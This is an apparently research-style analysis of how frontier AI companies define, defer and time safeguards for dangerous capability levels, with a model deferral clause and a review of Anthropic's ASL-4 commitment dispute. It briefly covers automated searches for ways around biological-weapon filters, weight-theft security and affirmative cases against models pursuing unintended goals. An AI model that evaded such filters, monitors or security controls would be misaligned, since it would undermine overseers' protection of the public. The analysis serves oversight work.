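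Outsiders can compare a company's sketch with its final safeguards and ask about every difference, even though weaker final safeguards wouldn't break a promise. If Anthropic defined a level like ASL-4 without external audits, for instance, it would be reasonable to ask what the company had learned since 2023 that made them unnecessary. A sketch also helps security staff prepare, particularly for measures that would be useful in almost any final version. It takes little effort to write, so a company that already has internal ideas about the next level has few good reasons not to publish one.

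#### Leaving a blank

Anthropic's 2023 table of levels contained only an ellipsis for ASL-5 and above. But its rule against further training without defined safeguards was meant to apply to all future levels, including these. OpenAI has a comparable rule for its Critical level. Microsoft's table gives the same deployment requirement for High and Critical models, "Further review and mitigations required", so it doesn't specify what more a Critical model needs. But if Microsoft finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until mitigation practices catch up.

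With a blank of this kind, outsiders can only partly check whether Microsoft stops. They can see whether a model is on sale, but unless an insider tells them, they can't see whether the company is still training it or whether its engineers use it every day. Microsoft also decides whether the rule applies, because it alone judges whether it has mitigated a risk "sufficiently".

A blank without a default rule gives readers nothing to check except whether the company eventually fills it. xAI, which develops the Grok models, left such a blank in its draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025). On a test of practical virology skills, where expert virologists averaged 22.1%, the draft set its threshold at "X%", with 15% as an example. xAI intended to choose the benchmarks and thresholds in a future version. By the end of the year, xAI (2025) described its framework as outlining quantitative thresholds.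 But the version that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026) gives no figures and refers to "risk tiers" for each kind of risk without stating them. xAI may have written the tiers down internally, but readers can't tell from the framework whether a given test result would cross one.

Microsoft added loss of control to its tracked capabilities in February 2026. It is still researching how to test models for this risk and how much of it to accept. Its pause rule covers the risk in principle, but without a test or an acceptance criterion, nobody can say when the pause should begin.

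### The parts of a deferral clause

A company that leaves any part of a safeguard level undefined needs a clause on how it will fill the gap. The clause needs to set a trigger, a deadline and a default rule, assign someone to approve the result, and require the company to publish it.

The trigger is the event that obliges the company to start writing. It should come before the capability threshold, so a warning-sign evaluation is the natural choice. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical capability level, in case a model reaches the level before the next full assessment. Crossing it leads to a response plan. The company can also move the alert threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Someone has to be able to correct a bad test, but a company that can move its own threshold may do so to avoid the inconvenience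 of responding.

Microsoft looks for early signs with benchmarks of general ability, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It runs them during and after the first phase of training, after later training and before deployment, and at least every six months. It prefers benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since scores near the maximum leave little room to measure further progress. A high score leads to deeper tests of dangerous abilities. It doesn't require Microsoft to start writing the missing Critical-level requirements, but Microsoft could make it a trigger for that too.

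The definition must be complete by a set deadline. Google DeepMind says it may determine the specific safeguards when a model reaches the relevant level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. It has already published its recommended security levels. For the other safeguards, waiting until then gives the company the best information but the least time to build them.

A default rule has to specify which activities stop. A company can stop selling a model, stop using it internally or stop training its successor, and each step is a greater loss to the company than the one before. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a critical level for misuse needs adequate deployment safeguards only before external release. For models that can automate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use. In both cases, the company can continue development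 without these safeguards if it considers the security of the weights adequate.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, introduced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026), also restricts development. A model is Critical if developing it further could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if deploying it would uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Meta will continue developing a Critical model only if it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The framework's summary table is looser and requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". The table also requires security for the model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", so Meta can cite cost as a reason to protect its most dangerous models less.

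The person who approves the safeguards should not be the person who most wants to release the model. Publication then lets others judge whether the approver was too lenient. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the April update overall but called its new governance section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon described work with external partners on threat modelling and on updating its thresholds. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which the company calls a living document, sets critical thresholds for weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research.

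The table shows how these companies handle a model at their highest levels.

| Company | Trigger | Deadline for safeguards | Default rule | Approval and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold just below the critical level | May choose specific measures once a model reaches the level | No general external release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk | Unnamed governance body; aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
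| Meta | Critical rating, based on tests without safeguards | Before deployment or further development | No deployment; development only if risks are acceptable | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk; public report on each release |
| Microsoft | Benchmark results, then deeper tests | Before deployment | Pause in development and deployment if it can't mitigate the risk | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates; public information on tests and risk rating |
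| Amazon | Tests before release show that a model exceeds a critical threshold | Before deployment | No deployment without appropriate safeguards | Safety reports on models in its Nova family |
| xAI | Assessment at least once a year and before wider release | Before proceeding | No development, release or use unless xAI finds the risk acceptable | No named approver; xAI documents its results |

The deadlines for safeguards all fall when the company has the model or is close to having it, and so knows which requirements would delay the release. Several default rules also depend on a judgement that risk is "acceptable" or safeguards "appropriate". A company that makes this judgement itself can find the risk acceptable with whatever safeguards it has, so the default rule can't force it to write anything down.

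The approval rules differ mainly in how much outsiders can learn about a decision. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk rating, and either of them can approve deployment, so the same people may decide how dangerous a model is and whether to release it. But Meta promises to publish its reasons, its test results and an explanation of anything it leaves out, so outsiders can at least see how the decision was made. Under xAI's framework, they would not learn who made the decision or why.

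### A model clause

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides sample wording for a whole framework, written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and based mainly on the European code of practice. The following clause covers only one level, for which the company has not yet specified safeguards.

1. This clause covers any model that reaches the capability threshold in Annex A.
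2. The safeguards must meet RAND's SL4. The company must also show, in a written affirmative case, that the remaining risk of catastrophe is below the limit in Annex A.
3. Annex B lists the measures that the company currently expects to use. The list is not binding. The company will review it every year and give a reason for each measure it removes.
4. The duty to specify the safeguards begins when any of the company's models, released or not, triggers the warning-sign evaluation in Annex A.
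5. The company will complete the specification within a stated number of months, and in any case before a model reaches the threshold.
6. If it misses either deadline, it will not train any model beyond the capabilities of the one that triggered the evaluation. It will not release or internally use a model that has reached the threshold, except to test its safety. This halt ends only when the company has published the specification and put the safeguards in place.
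7. The board must approve the specification after receiving a written opinion from an independent reviewer. Executives responsible for releasing the model may not vote.
8. The company will publish the specification, the opinion and all differences from Annex B at least 30 days before relying on them. It may withhold details that would help an attacker if the reviewer has seen them and describes what is missing.
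9. Changes to this clause or to Annex A require the same approval and notice.

The clause fixes the threshold, the security objective and the burden of proof, which a company can state before it knows what the model will be like. It leaves the measures open because they depend most on how the model works. SL4 is only an example. It is the highest level Google DeepMind recommends for any of its thresholds, and a more realistic target than SL5. But if stealing the model would justify a top-priority operation by a state, the company should write SL5 and accept that the halt may last until governments help.

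The limit on risk in Annex A is the hardest part to write. Without a number, the company could call almost any risk acceptable. Requiring a number may lead the company to produce a precise-looking estimate that nobody can verify, but the clause requires one because a reviewer can then ask how the company arrived at its estimate and which assumptions would push the risk over the limit.

Annex B requires the company to publish its guesses but does not penalize it for being wrong. The company must explain why it removes a safeguard, but not why it adds one, because it needs little encouragement to explain additions and might prefer to drop an expensive safeguard quietly.

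The trigger includes unreleased models because a company may use a model internally for months before customers see it. Google DeepMind requires its full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, which could be too late to start writing the definition of safeguards. The trigger also depends only on the test result, so the company can't avoid the duty by deciding afterwards that the test was too sensitive. If the test was faulty, the company can replace it under the last paragraph, with the reviewer's opinion on record.

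The first deadline, a fixed number of months, keeps a company from working on the definition indefinitely while its models approach the threshold. The second matters if progress is faster than expected and a model reaches the threshold before those months are over. The clause leaves the number of months blank because it depends on how long the safeguards take to build.

The halt stops progress towards more dangerous models but leaves existing products on sale. This makes the halt less expensive, so the company is more likely to keep its promise. In 2023, Anthropic committed to manage its finances so that it could survive a pause in training, and to keep supplying its partners with models that had already passed their safety tests. The clause requires the safeguards to be in place before the halt ends, because otherwise the company could resume training as soon as it had published a document.

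An independent reviewer can't stop the board from approving a weak specification, but the board has to consider the reviewer's objection first, and the public will see it too. The 30 days' notice gives outsiders time to respond before the company acts. Microsoft, by contrast, may publish a material revision of its framework up to 30 days after adopting it, so it could release a model under terms that nobody outside the company has read.

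The clause has no exception for emergencies or reckless competitors. Anthropic's first policy had one, which let the company loosen its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would first consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. A company could add such an exception here, and without one it might abandon the whole clause under pressure. But it can already amend the clause with 30 days' notice, so it should limit any exception to emergencies that can't wait that long.

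## Setting the deadline early enough to build the safeguards

A company can find the right number of months for such a clause by estimating the earliest date on which a model might reach the capability threshold and counting backwards. It subtracts the lead time, which is how long it takes to build and test the safeguards once it has specified them, and then the time it needs to write the specification. It has to begin work on the definition by the resulting date.

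### The timing condition

Anthropic's 2023 promise didn't use calendar dates. It tied the definition of each level to the moment when a model reached the level below. If the company starts writing at that moment, the safeguards will be ready in time only if

time between the two thresholds > time to specify the safeguards + lead time

If the company has already finished the specification when a model reaches the lower threshold, only the lead time has to fit into the gap. The following example uses assumed figures:

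- The upper threshold is three capability doublings above the lower one.
- Capability doubles every four months.
- Writing the specification takes six months.
- Building and testing the safeguards takes 24 months.

Three doublings take 12 months, but the company needs 30 months to build the safeguards, so they arrive 18 months after the first model that requires them. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

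| Change | Months available | Months needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 30 | 18 months late |
| Specification is finished at the lower threshold | 12 | 24 | 12 months late |
| Capability doubles every eight months | 24 | 30 | 6 months late |
| Lead time falls to six months | 12 | 12 | Just in time |
| Writing starts 18 months before the lower threshold | 30 | 30 | Just in time |

Writing the definition faster helps little, because most of the delay comes from building the safeguards. Even if a company finishes the definition on schedule, at the lower threshold, its safeguards will be a year late.

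A default rule turns this shortfall into a halt of the same length. The deferral can still be safe, but an 18-month halt is much harder to keep to than one of a few weeks.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses a similar conflict between the time safety work needs and the time available. In its economic model, a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. In the main scenario, the strongest AI model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all of the developer's computing power. Development may last up to 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12-month permitted delay, so there seems to be enough time.

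But nobody knows how productive safety research will be. If it were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the same work would take more than 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises. To keep both, research would have to be at least 57% as productive as assumed, and in practice more than that, because development needs computing power too. The scenario's figures are informed guesses, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The argument doesn't depend on them, though. When a safeguard requires new science, its lead time is uncertain, and a company that plans for the expected lead time will be late whenever the research takes longer than expected.

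Gan also gives a reason to do the safety work first. Computing power keeps growing while a developer waits. In the scenario, a developer that starts a year late can repeat its original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. However, a late pause can't protect anyone during the months before it began.

### The interval from High to Critical

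OpenAI launched the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model called Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold. The interval was 208 days, or just under seven months, compared with the assumed 12 months.

These are the dates of a launch and an announcement, and the models may have crossed the thresholds at other times. The true interval could be shorter, because Astra had its abilities before OpenAI finished assessing them, or longer, because an earlier model may have reached High without anyone noticing. This is also only one interval, at one company and for one kind of danger. Still, a company that planned its safeguards around a 12-month gap would have had too little time in this case.

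A company that waits until High to begin work on Critical safeguards can therefore rely only on those it can specify and build within about seven months. Some safeguards can be built in that time. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections, but it was mostly extending software it had improved with each launch since February. Measures that require a new building or a new kind of chip could not have been ready within seven months.

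A company can also leave itself no time to build safeguards before they are needed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised OpenAI's framework because its halt begins only when a model has passed the Critical threshold. A model could then have Critical abilities and be dangerous during development before anyone had detected those abilities or built adequate protection. The assessment called for a credible plan to pause before such abilities appear.

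### How long the safeguards take to build

In 2023, Anthropic estimated that sufficient security for ASL-4 would probably require "multiple years of advance planning". The following year, RAND wrote that if AI advanced rapidly, protecting model weights would require investments "starting today". A company could not work out from either statement when the security work would be finished.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, has given more specific estimates. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The group's co-lead, Thiergart (2025), set a target of three years, "ideally shorter", in her May talk *Security*. She guessed that most leading developers were then finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the infrastructure work had to happen within one to two years, and that the effort was probably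 about three years late.

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft of the requirements that take longest to meet. They aimed for 2028 or 2029 and wrote that companies would have to start immediately to keep that option open. The draft gives several reasons why companies can't add these protections at short notice:

- The models must run in windowless, shielded rooms that don't leak electromagnetic signals, and builders have to include most of the shielding during construction.
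- AI chips need to protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Chipmakers take years to develop such features, so AI companies have to influence the design at an early stage.
- The network that holds the models must have no connection to outside networks. Within it, the weights must stay in enclaves, each in a single facility and with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.
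- Staff with access to the weights need much deeper vetting than private companies normally carry out, and this may require help from the government.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which is about protecting the methods behind AI models, warned that some measures against the most capable states might require government support and years of preparation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built facilities for running trained models at SL5, the highest security level. If companies need such facilities, they will also need time to find sites and build them.

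Nobody has yet protected a commercial AI model at SL5, so all these figures are forecasts. They come largely from people who want companies to start sooner and might overstate the urgency. But security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who would have to do much of the work there, contributed to the Task Force's draft, though they didn't necessarily endorse all of it.

Thiergart and colleagues also distinguish between preparing for SL5 and activating it. They want companies to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the slow work is already done. In the example above, a lead time of six months was just short enough. A company can therefore safely defer much of a security level if it settles the slow parts first. It has to decide years ahead whether it will need an isolated facility and which features its chips must have, but it can leave the rules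 for individual user accounts until much later.

#### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic publishes its plans for safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and records changes to them. In May 2026, it said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might be developed. In the 19 October version, it considered it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both judgements are right, such models could arrive before isolated networks, one of the main protections for their weights, are ready.

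The roadmap also provides some evidence of how long it takes to specify such a measure. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic set a goal of listing the components it would need for extreme security and making a preliminary estimate of the costs and timelines. The original deadline was 15 May, according to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier targets. The company moved it to 30 September to free resources for other security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It met the new deadline, so the inventory took about six months, although Anthropic had explored the systems with the longest lead times mainly through software prototypes and had not focused on physical security. The delay may well have been the right decision, but it shows that specifying future safeguards competes with improving present ones, often for the same people. A company therefore shouldn't assume that it can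 write the definition quickly once it becomes urgent.

Other safeguards are much faster to build. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of automating the search for ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. It finished in October, almost three months early. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission on all 24 combinations of test question and filter. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions had taken weeks to months. Automated testing can also shorten the lead time of later filters, since that lead time includes testing.

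Each safeguard should have its own deadline, based on how long it takes to build, rather than one deadline for the whole safeguard level. If a filter takes three months to build and a secure facility takes three years, a shared deadline would have to be early enough for the facility, and the company would have to specify the filter long before it knows which attacks the filter must stop.

### How much warning the 2023 buffer gave

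The arithmetic behind the safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy is easiest to follow with invented units of effective compute. Suppose the capability threshold lies at 600 units:

1. Anthropic sets the warning-sign evaluation to trigger at one sixth of the threshold, which is 100 units.
2. It tests a model at 99 units, and the evaluation just fails to trigger.
3. The next test is due after a fourfold increase, at 396 units.
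4. This time the evaluation triggers. The model has reached 66% of the threshold, or about two thirds.

In the worst case, the model's effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches the threshold. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue safely while staff ran the tests.

Comparing the buffer with a lead time requires converting it into months. Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is a fourfold increase per year. Better methods add another factor of 2.8 per year, since according to RAND, the computing power language models need for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Together, the two trends multiply effective compute by about 11 per year.

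At that rate, effective compute takes about nine months to grow sixfold and two months to grow by a factor of 1.5. The buffer would have given Anthropic between two and nine months' warning, depending on when the test fell. These are industry averages from different periods, and one company's growth may be faster or slower. But if ASL-4 security takes multiple years to put in place, even several times as much warning would be too little.

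Anthropic designed the buffer to stop a model from overshooting the threshold, and intended a pause in training to provide the time for building safeguards. The company also suggested that higher levels might need a larger buffer or a test after every twofold increase. Testing twice as often would detect the model in the example at 198 units or earlier, a third of the way to the threshold, which leaves about five months. No testing schedule can give more than nine months' warning if the trigger stays at one sixth of the threshold.

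Lowering the trigger would help, but to give 30 months' warning at this rate of growth, it would have to lie more than 400 times below the threshold. A model that far below might fail every relevant task, and the company would then learn nothing from the test about when the danger would arrive. For safeguards with long lead times, a company has to rely on forecasts instead. Anthropic promised to forecast each new model's capabilities before training it, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next level, but it didn't treat these forecasts as hard commitments.

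#### Gains without more compute

The buffer also assumes that effective compute captures everything that makes a model more dangerous. Effective compute includes better training methods by definition, and Anthropic planned to measure it by tracking the model's capabilities, such as how well the model predicted text it hadn't seen. But better tools, better instructions or more time to work on a task can make a finished model more capable without necessarily changing its score on such a measure.

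In the worst case above, the remaining margin is a factor of about 1.5. If new tools improved performance as much as doubling effective compute, the model at 396 units would perform like one at 792, well above the threshold. Anthropic tried to guard against this by also testing every three months, whether or not effective compute had increased fourfold. This works if three months of improvements in tools and fine-tuning raise performance by less than the remaining margin, but nobody could guarantee that they would.

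The policy included rules in case the buffer failed. If a model passed the threshold during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior staff would decide whether it was dangerous enough to delete. If a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. These measures can limit the damage, but they leave no time to design new safeguards. Anthropic has replaced this policy several times since 2023, but any company that waits for a test result before it starts designing safeguards faces the same difficulty.

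### When the tests give no clear answer

A trigger is useful only if the company can tell whether a model has reached it. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that this was harder than it had expected. Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company was very uncertain whether they had passed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave its inconclusive biology tests as the example. A model that answers biology questions well may still be little help to someone in a laboratory.

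The more direct test is to put people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

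The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the group with AI models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and generally got further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled all tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made people worse, to 2.62.

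The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It still provides evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk, since newer models and users with more practice might achieve more.

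Two of the companies released stronger models during the trial, and the researchers gave participants access to them. When they published the results on 18 February 2026, more powerful models were available. Publication came 237 days after the first session, which is longer than the 208 days between OpenAI's first High launch and its Critical designation. The two figures concern different dangers, but they suggest that a company could reach the upper threshold before learning whether it had crossed the lower one.

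If the company begins writing only after it has confirmed that a model has reached the lower threshold, the time between the thresholds must therefore also cover the test. An eight-month laboratory trial would increase the shortfall in the original example from 18 months to 26. If the results are ambiguous and nobody can establish that a model has reached the threshold, a deadline tied to reaching it may never arrive.

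### Acting before the answer is known

When test results were ambiguous, Anthropic acted as if the model had crossed the threshold and put the relevant safeguards in place without waiting for proof. This is a sensible policy if the safeguards exist, because the protection is there in time if it is needed. A false alarm means the company has spent money on unnecessary protection and some customers have run into needless refusals.

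ASL-3 shows that this can work. Because Anthropic had already written the standard, it had specific measures to put into effect in May 2025, such as filters for dangerous requests, limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve sensitive operations. Anthropic expected its first implementation to be imperfect and planned to improve it. It later reported that the burden on its operations had been reasonable.

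If a model reaches a capability level without written safeguards, the company has nothing comparable to activate. It can extend its existing protections, as Anthropic plans to do if its models become able to help expert teams develop far more destructive chemical or biological weapons. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, along with policy recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. These protections may be enough, but Anthropic originally designed them against attackers with fewer resources and less expertise.

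The company could also apply its default rule and halt development. But a halt is far more disruptive than an unnecessary filter, so a company that would readily switch on a filter because of an ambiguous test is unlikely to stop development for the same reason.

Two releases in April 2026 show what happens when a threshold is missing as well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on TLO, a test of cyberattack ability. GPT-5.5 completed the test in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and restricted some uses to trusted customers. Mythos Preview completed the test in six of ten attempts and, according to the comparison, also met OpenAI's definition of High. But it triggered no protocol at Anthropic, whose policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic could still choose its own precautions,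 but outsiders had no written requirement to compare them with.

Precaution would be more useful if companies applied it earlier, when deciding whether to start writing the next level of safeguards. An ambiguous result should be enough to oblige a company to start, so that it can't avoid the duty by arguing that the evidence is inconclusive. A false alarm at that stage takes up some months of staff time and produces a draft that the company will probably need later.

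For safeguards that take years to build, even an ambiguous test result may come too late, so the company also needs a calendar date. It can set one by counting back from the earliest date on which it considers the dangerous ability plausible. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic puts that date at early 2027. If the safeguards for such models take six months to specify and 24 to build, as in the example, work on the specification should have begun in mid-2024.

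## What Anthropic did when its deadline came

The event that Anthropic had set as the deadline for its 2023 promise came in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. By then it had written thresholds for ASL-4 but almost nothing about ASL-4 safeguards. A journalist accused it of abandoning a commitment. Anthropic answered that it had revised the policy since making the promise and that the ASL-4 thresholds existed. Both could cite the company's own words, because Anthropic had stated the promise in several ways.

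### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In its general description of the policy, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In the same sentence, it said that it was defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, and for those levels it listed both dangerous capabilities and safeguards. "Define" would naturally mean the same thing for ASL-4. An ASL is also primarily a set of safety measures, so defining one requires saying what the measures are.

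Under the narrower, numbered commitment, Anthropic would define the "evaluations" for ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. In its list of ASL-3 measures, it explained that this meant defining ASL-4 capabilities and setting out a procedure for detecting their warning signs. It didn't mention safeguards there, and elsewhere in the document it admitted that it did not yet know the right ones. Lawyers often let a detailed provision prevail over a general one, and that principle favors the narrow reading.

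The default rule, which barred further training near an undefined level, did cover safeguards. But for ASL-4 it would apply only once a model was close to that level, which could be long after the first ASL-3 model.

These statements are compatible if the thresholds and tests were due at ASL-3 and the safeguards only near ASL-4. Anthropic could then have approached ASL-4 without having written anything about the ASL-4 safeguards, but it would have had to stop there. Hubinger, who had helped draft the policy, described it similarly in a 2023 comment that thezvi later reprinted. He told a critic that Anthropic had committed to develop, by the time it reached ASL-3, conditions that would halt scaling after ASL-3. These conditions sound more like thresholds than safeguards, but people deciding whether to trust the company would have learned from his comment that a halt was a real possibility.

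The deadlines also differed. The numbered commitment was due before training continued past the point where the ASL-3 evaluations triggered. That is earlier than the release of the first ASL-3 model, which is when a company might be said to "reach" ASL-3. The release of Claude Opus 4 is therefore the latest plausible deadline.

### How the promise changed before it came due

Anthropic first rewrote the policy in October 2024, as version 2.0. It stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term only for safeguards. It called the capability thresholds for ASL-4 "forthcoming" and promised that before deploying any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, it would test the model against those thresholds. The 2023 version had required the thresholds before Anthropic trained such a model, so the change gave the company more time.

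Version 2.0 also made it harder to tell when the original deadline had arrived. Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough below each threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. But the 2023 deadline depended on ASL-3 evaluations being triggered, and version 2.0 no longer had a fixed set of them.

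Anthropic also removed one of the two ways a model could reach ASL-3. In 2023, early signs of self-replication were enough. From October 2024, the same abilities led only to further testing and faster preparation, because the company had concluded that they did not require ASL-3 safeguards at the levels it had first considered. That conclusion may well be right, but the change also meant that a model with these abilities, but without dangerous knowledge of weapons, would no longer trigger the ASL-4 deadline.

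Anthropic added the missing thresholds in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025. The table shows them with AI R&D-4, a lower threshold for automated AI research.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | Raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team | Expected to be ASL-4 security and deployment safeguards, with details in "a future update" |
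| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably an affirmative case |

The thresholds were fairly precise. For AI R&D-5, Anthropic asked whether effective compute would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It estimated the average from three factors:

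- Computing power used for training grew 4.2-fold per year.
- Better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8.
- Improvements made after training added a factor of about 3, by an informal estimate.

Multiplying these gives growth of about 35-fold per year. Fitting two years of such growth into one would mean 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

The safeguards were much less precise. ASL-4 security had an objective, to stop states from stealing the weights, but no list of measures, and ASL-4 deployment safeguards had neither. Anthropic had, however, described one safeguard in more detail than before. In October 2024 it had expected automated AI research to require "a strong affirmative case" about models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Five months later, it specified that the case must identify the most immediate risks of this kind, explain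 how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels, and present the evidence on the model's abilities, its alignment (whether it pursues the intended goals) and the protections around it.

In the change log of version 2.1, Anthropic also said it was dropping its commitment to define the next level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the current level. It considered the commitment needlessly complex because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

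The reason has some merit. As the table shows, different abilities call for different mixtures of protection, and AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security even though its number suggests ASL-4. But this is a reason to stop bundling thresholds into levels, not to stop preparing tests one step ahead. The company could have promised to prepare them separately for weapons and for AI research.

Version 2.1 also set a new deadline: Anthropic would describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. This kept a default rule that no model could cross a threshold before its safeguards were written. But the 2023 rule had required Anthropic to stop training when a model came close to the next level, while the new deadline applied only at the threshold itself. Anthropic had also dropped its sixfold safety buffer in October 2024,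 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure, and had doubled the longest interval between full tests from three months to six. These changes left less room for error, even though stopping exactly at a threshold requires more accurate tests than stopping well below it.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Its only recorded change narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic left the thresholds, the new deadline and the phrase "a future update" unchanged. This policy was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4 eight days later.

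### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the charge on the day of the release, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). He quoted the general statement from 2023 and took it to mean that Anthropic would not release an ASL-3 model until it had defined ASL-4. The company was now treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, but its policy still did not define ASL-4. Even so, it had announced that it had "ruled out" the model needing the ASL-4 standard.

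An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After Obsolete published its article, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. An Anthropic employee made the same point in an online discussion where Mikhail Samin had repeated the charge. Samin retracted it and apologised, saying he now remembered the original commitment as being about thresholds, not safeguards.

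The employee had named CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the ASL-4 thresholds. Lovely pointed out that AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, and that AI R&D-5 was the threshold tied to ASL-4. If an employee could confuse the two, outsiders had little chance of following the numbering. The mistake didn't affect the main point, because CBRN-4 was an ASL-4 threshold and Anthropic had tested the model against it.

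Lovely accepted that the thresholds existed but did not withdraw his charge. Obsolete's updated article noted that Anthropic had also promised warning-sign evaluations before training ASL-3 models, and that its policy still contained no detailed ones. This is his better argument because it holds even on the narrow reading.

Another participant in the discussion asked whether a threshold meant anything without at least a rough standard attached. It does, because Anthropic could test whether a model would substantially help a state weapons programme without having decided what to do if it would. "Ruling out" the need for ASL-4 was therefore a meaningful claim, but it was useful only as long as models would not provide that much help.

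The word "quietly" in Lovely's headline was partly fair. Anthropic had recorded the removal in the published policy's change log. But as Obsolete explained in a correction, the company's main version-history page did not highlight the change, which appeared only in a marked-up document linked from that page. The spokesperson also pointed to the October 2024 revision, although the company had recorded the removal in March 2025.

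### What Anthropic kept, changed and missed

The table compares the possible requirements of the 2023 text with the situation when Claude Opus 4 appeared.

| Requirement | Situation in May 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define ASL-4 capabilities | Anthropic had published CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 in March | Kept by release, though perhaps not by the earlier training deadline |
| Define warning-sign evaluations for ASL-4 | Anthropic had tested the model against higher thresholds and published the results, but its policy set out no such tests in advance | Partly met in practice, after the company had withdrawn the promise |
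| Define ASL-4 safeguards | A security objective, and nothing on deployment | Missed on the broad reading |
| Stop training near ASL-4 until its safeguards exist | Anthropic judged the model to be below the ASL-4 thresholds | Never put to the test |

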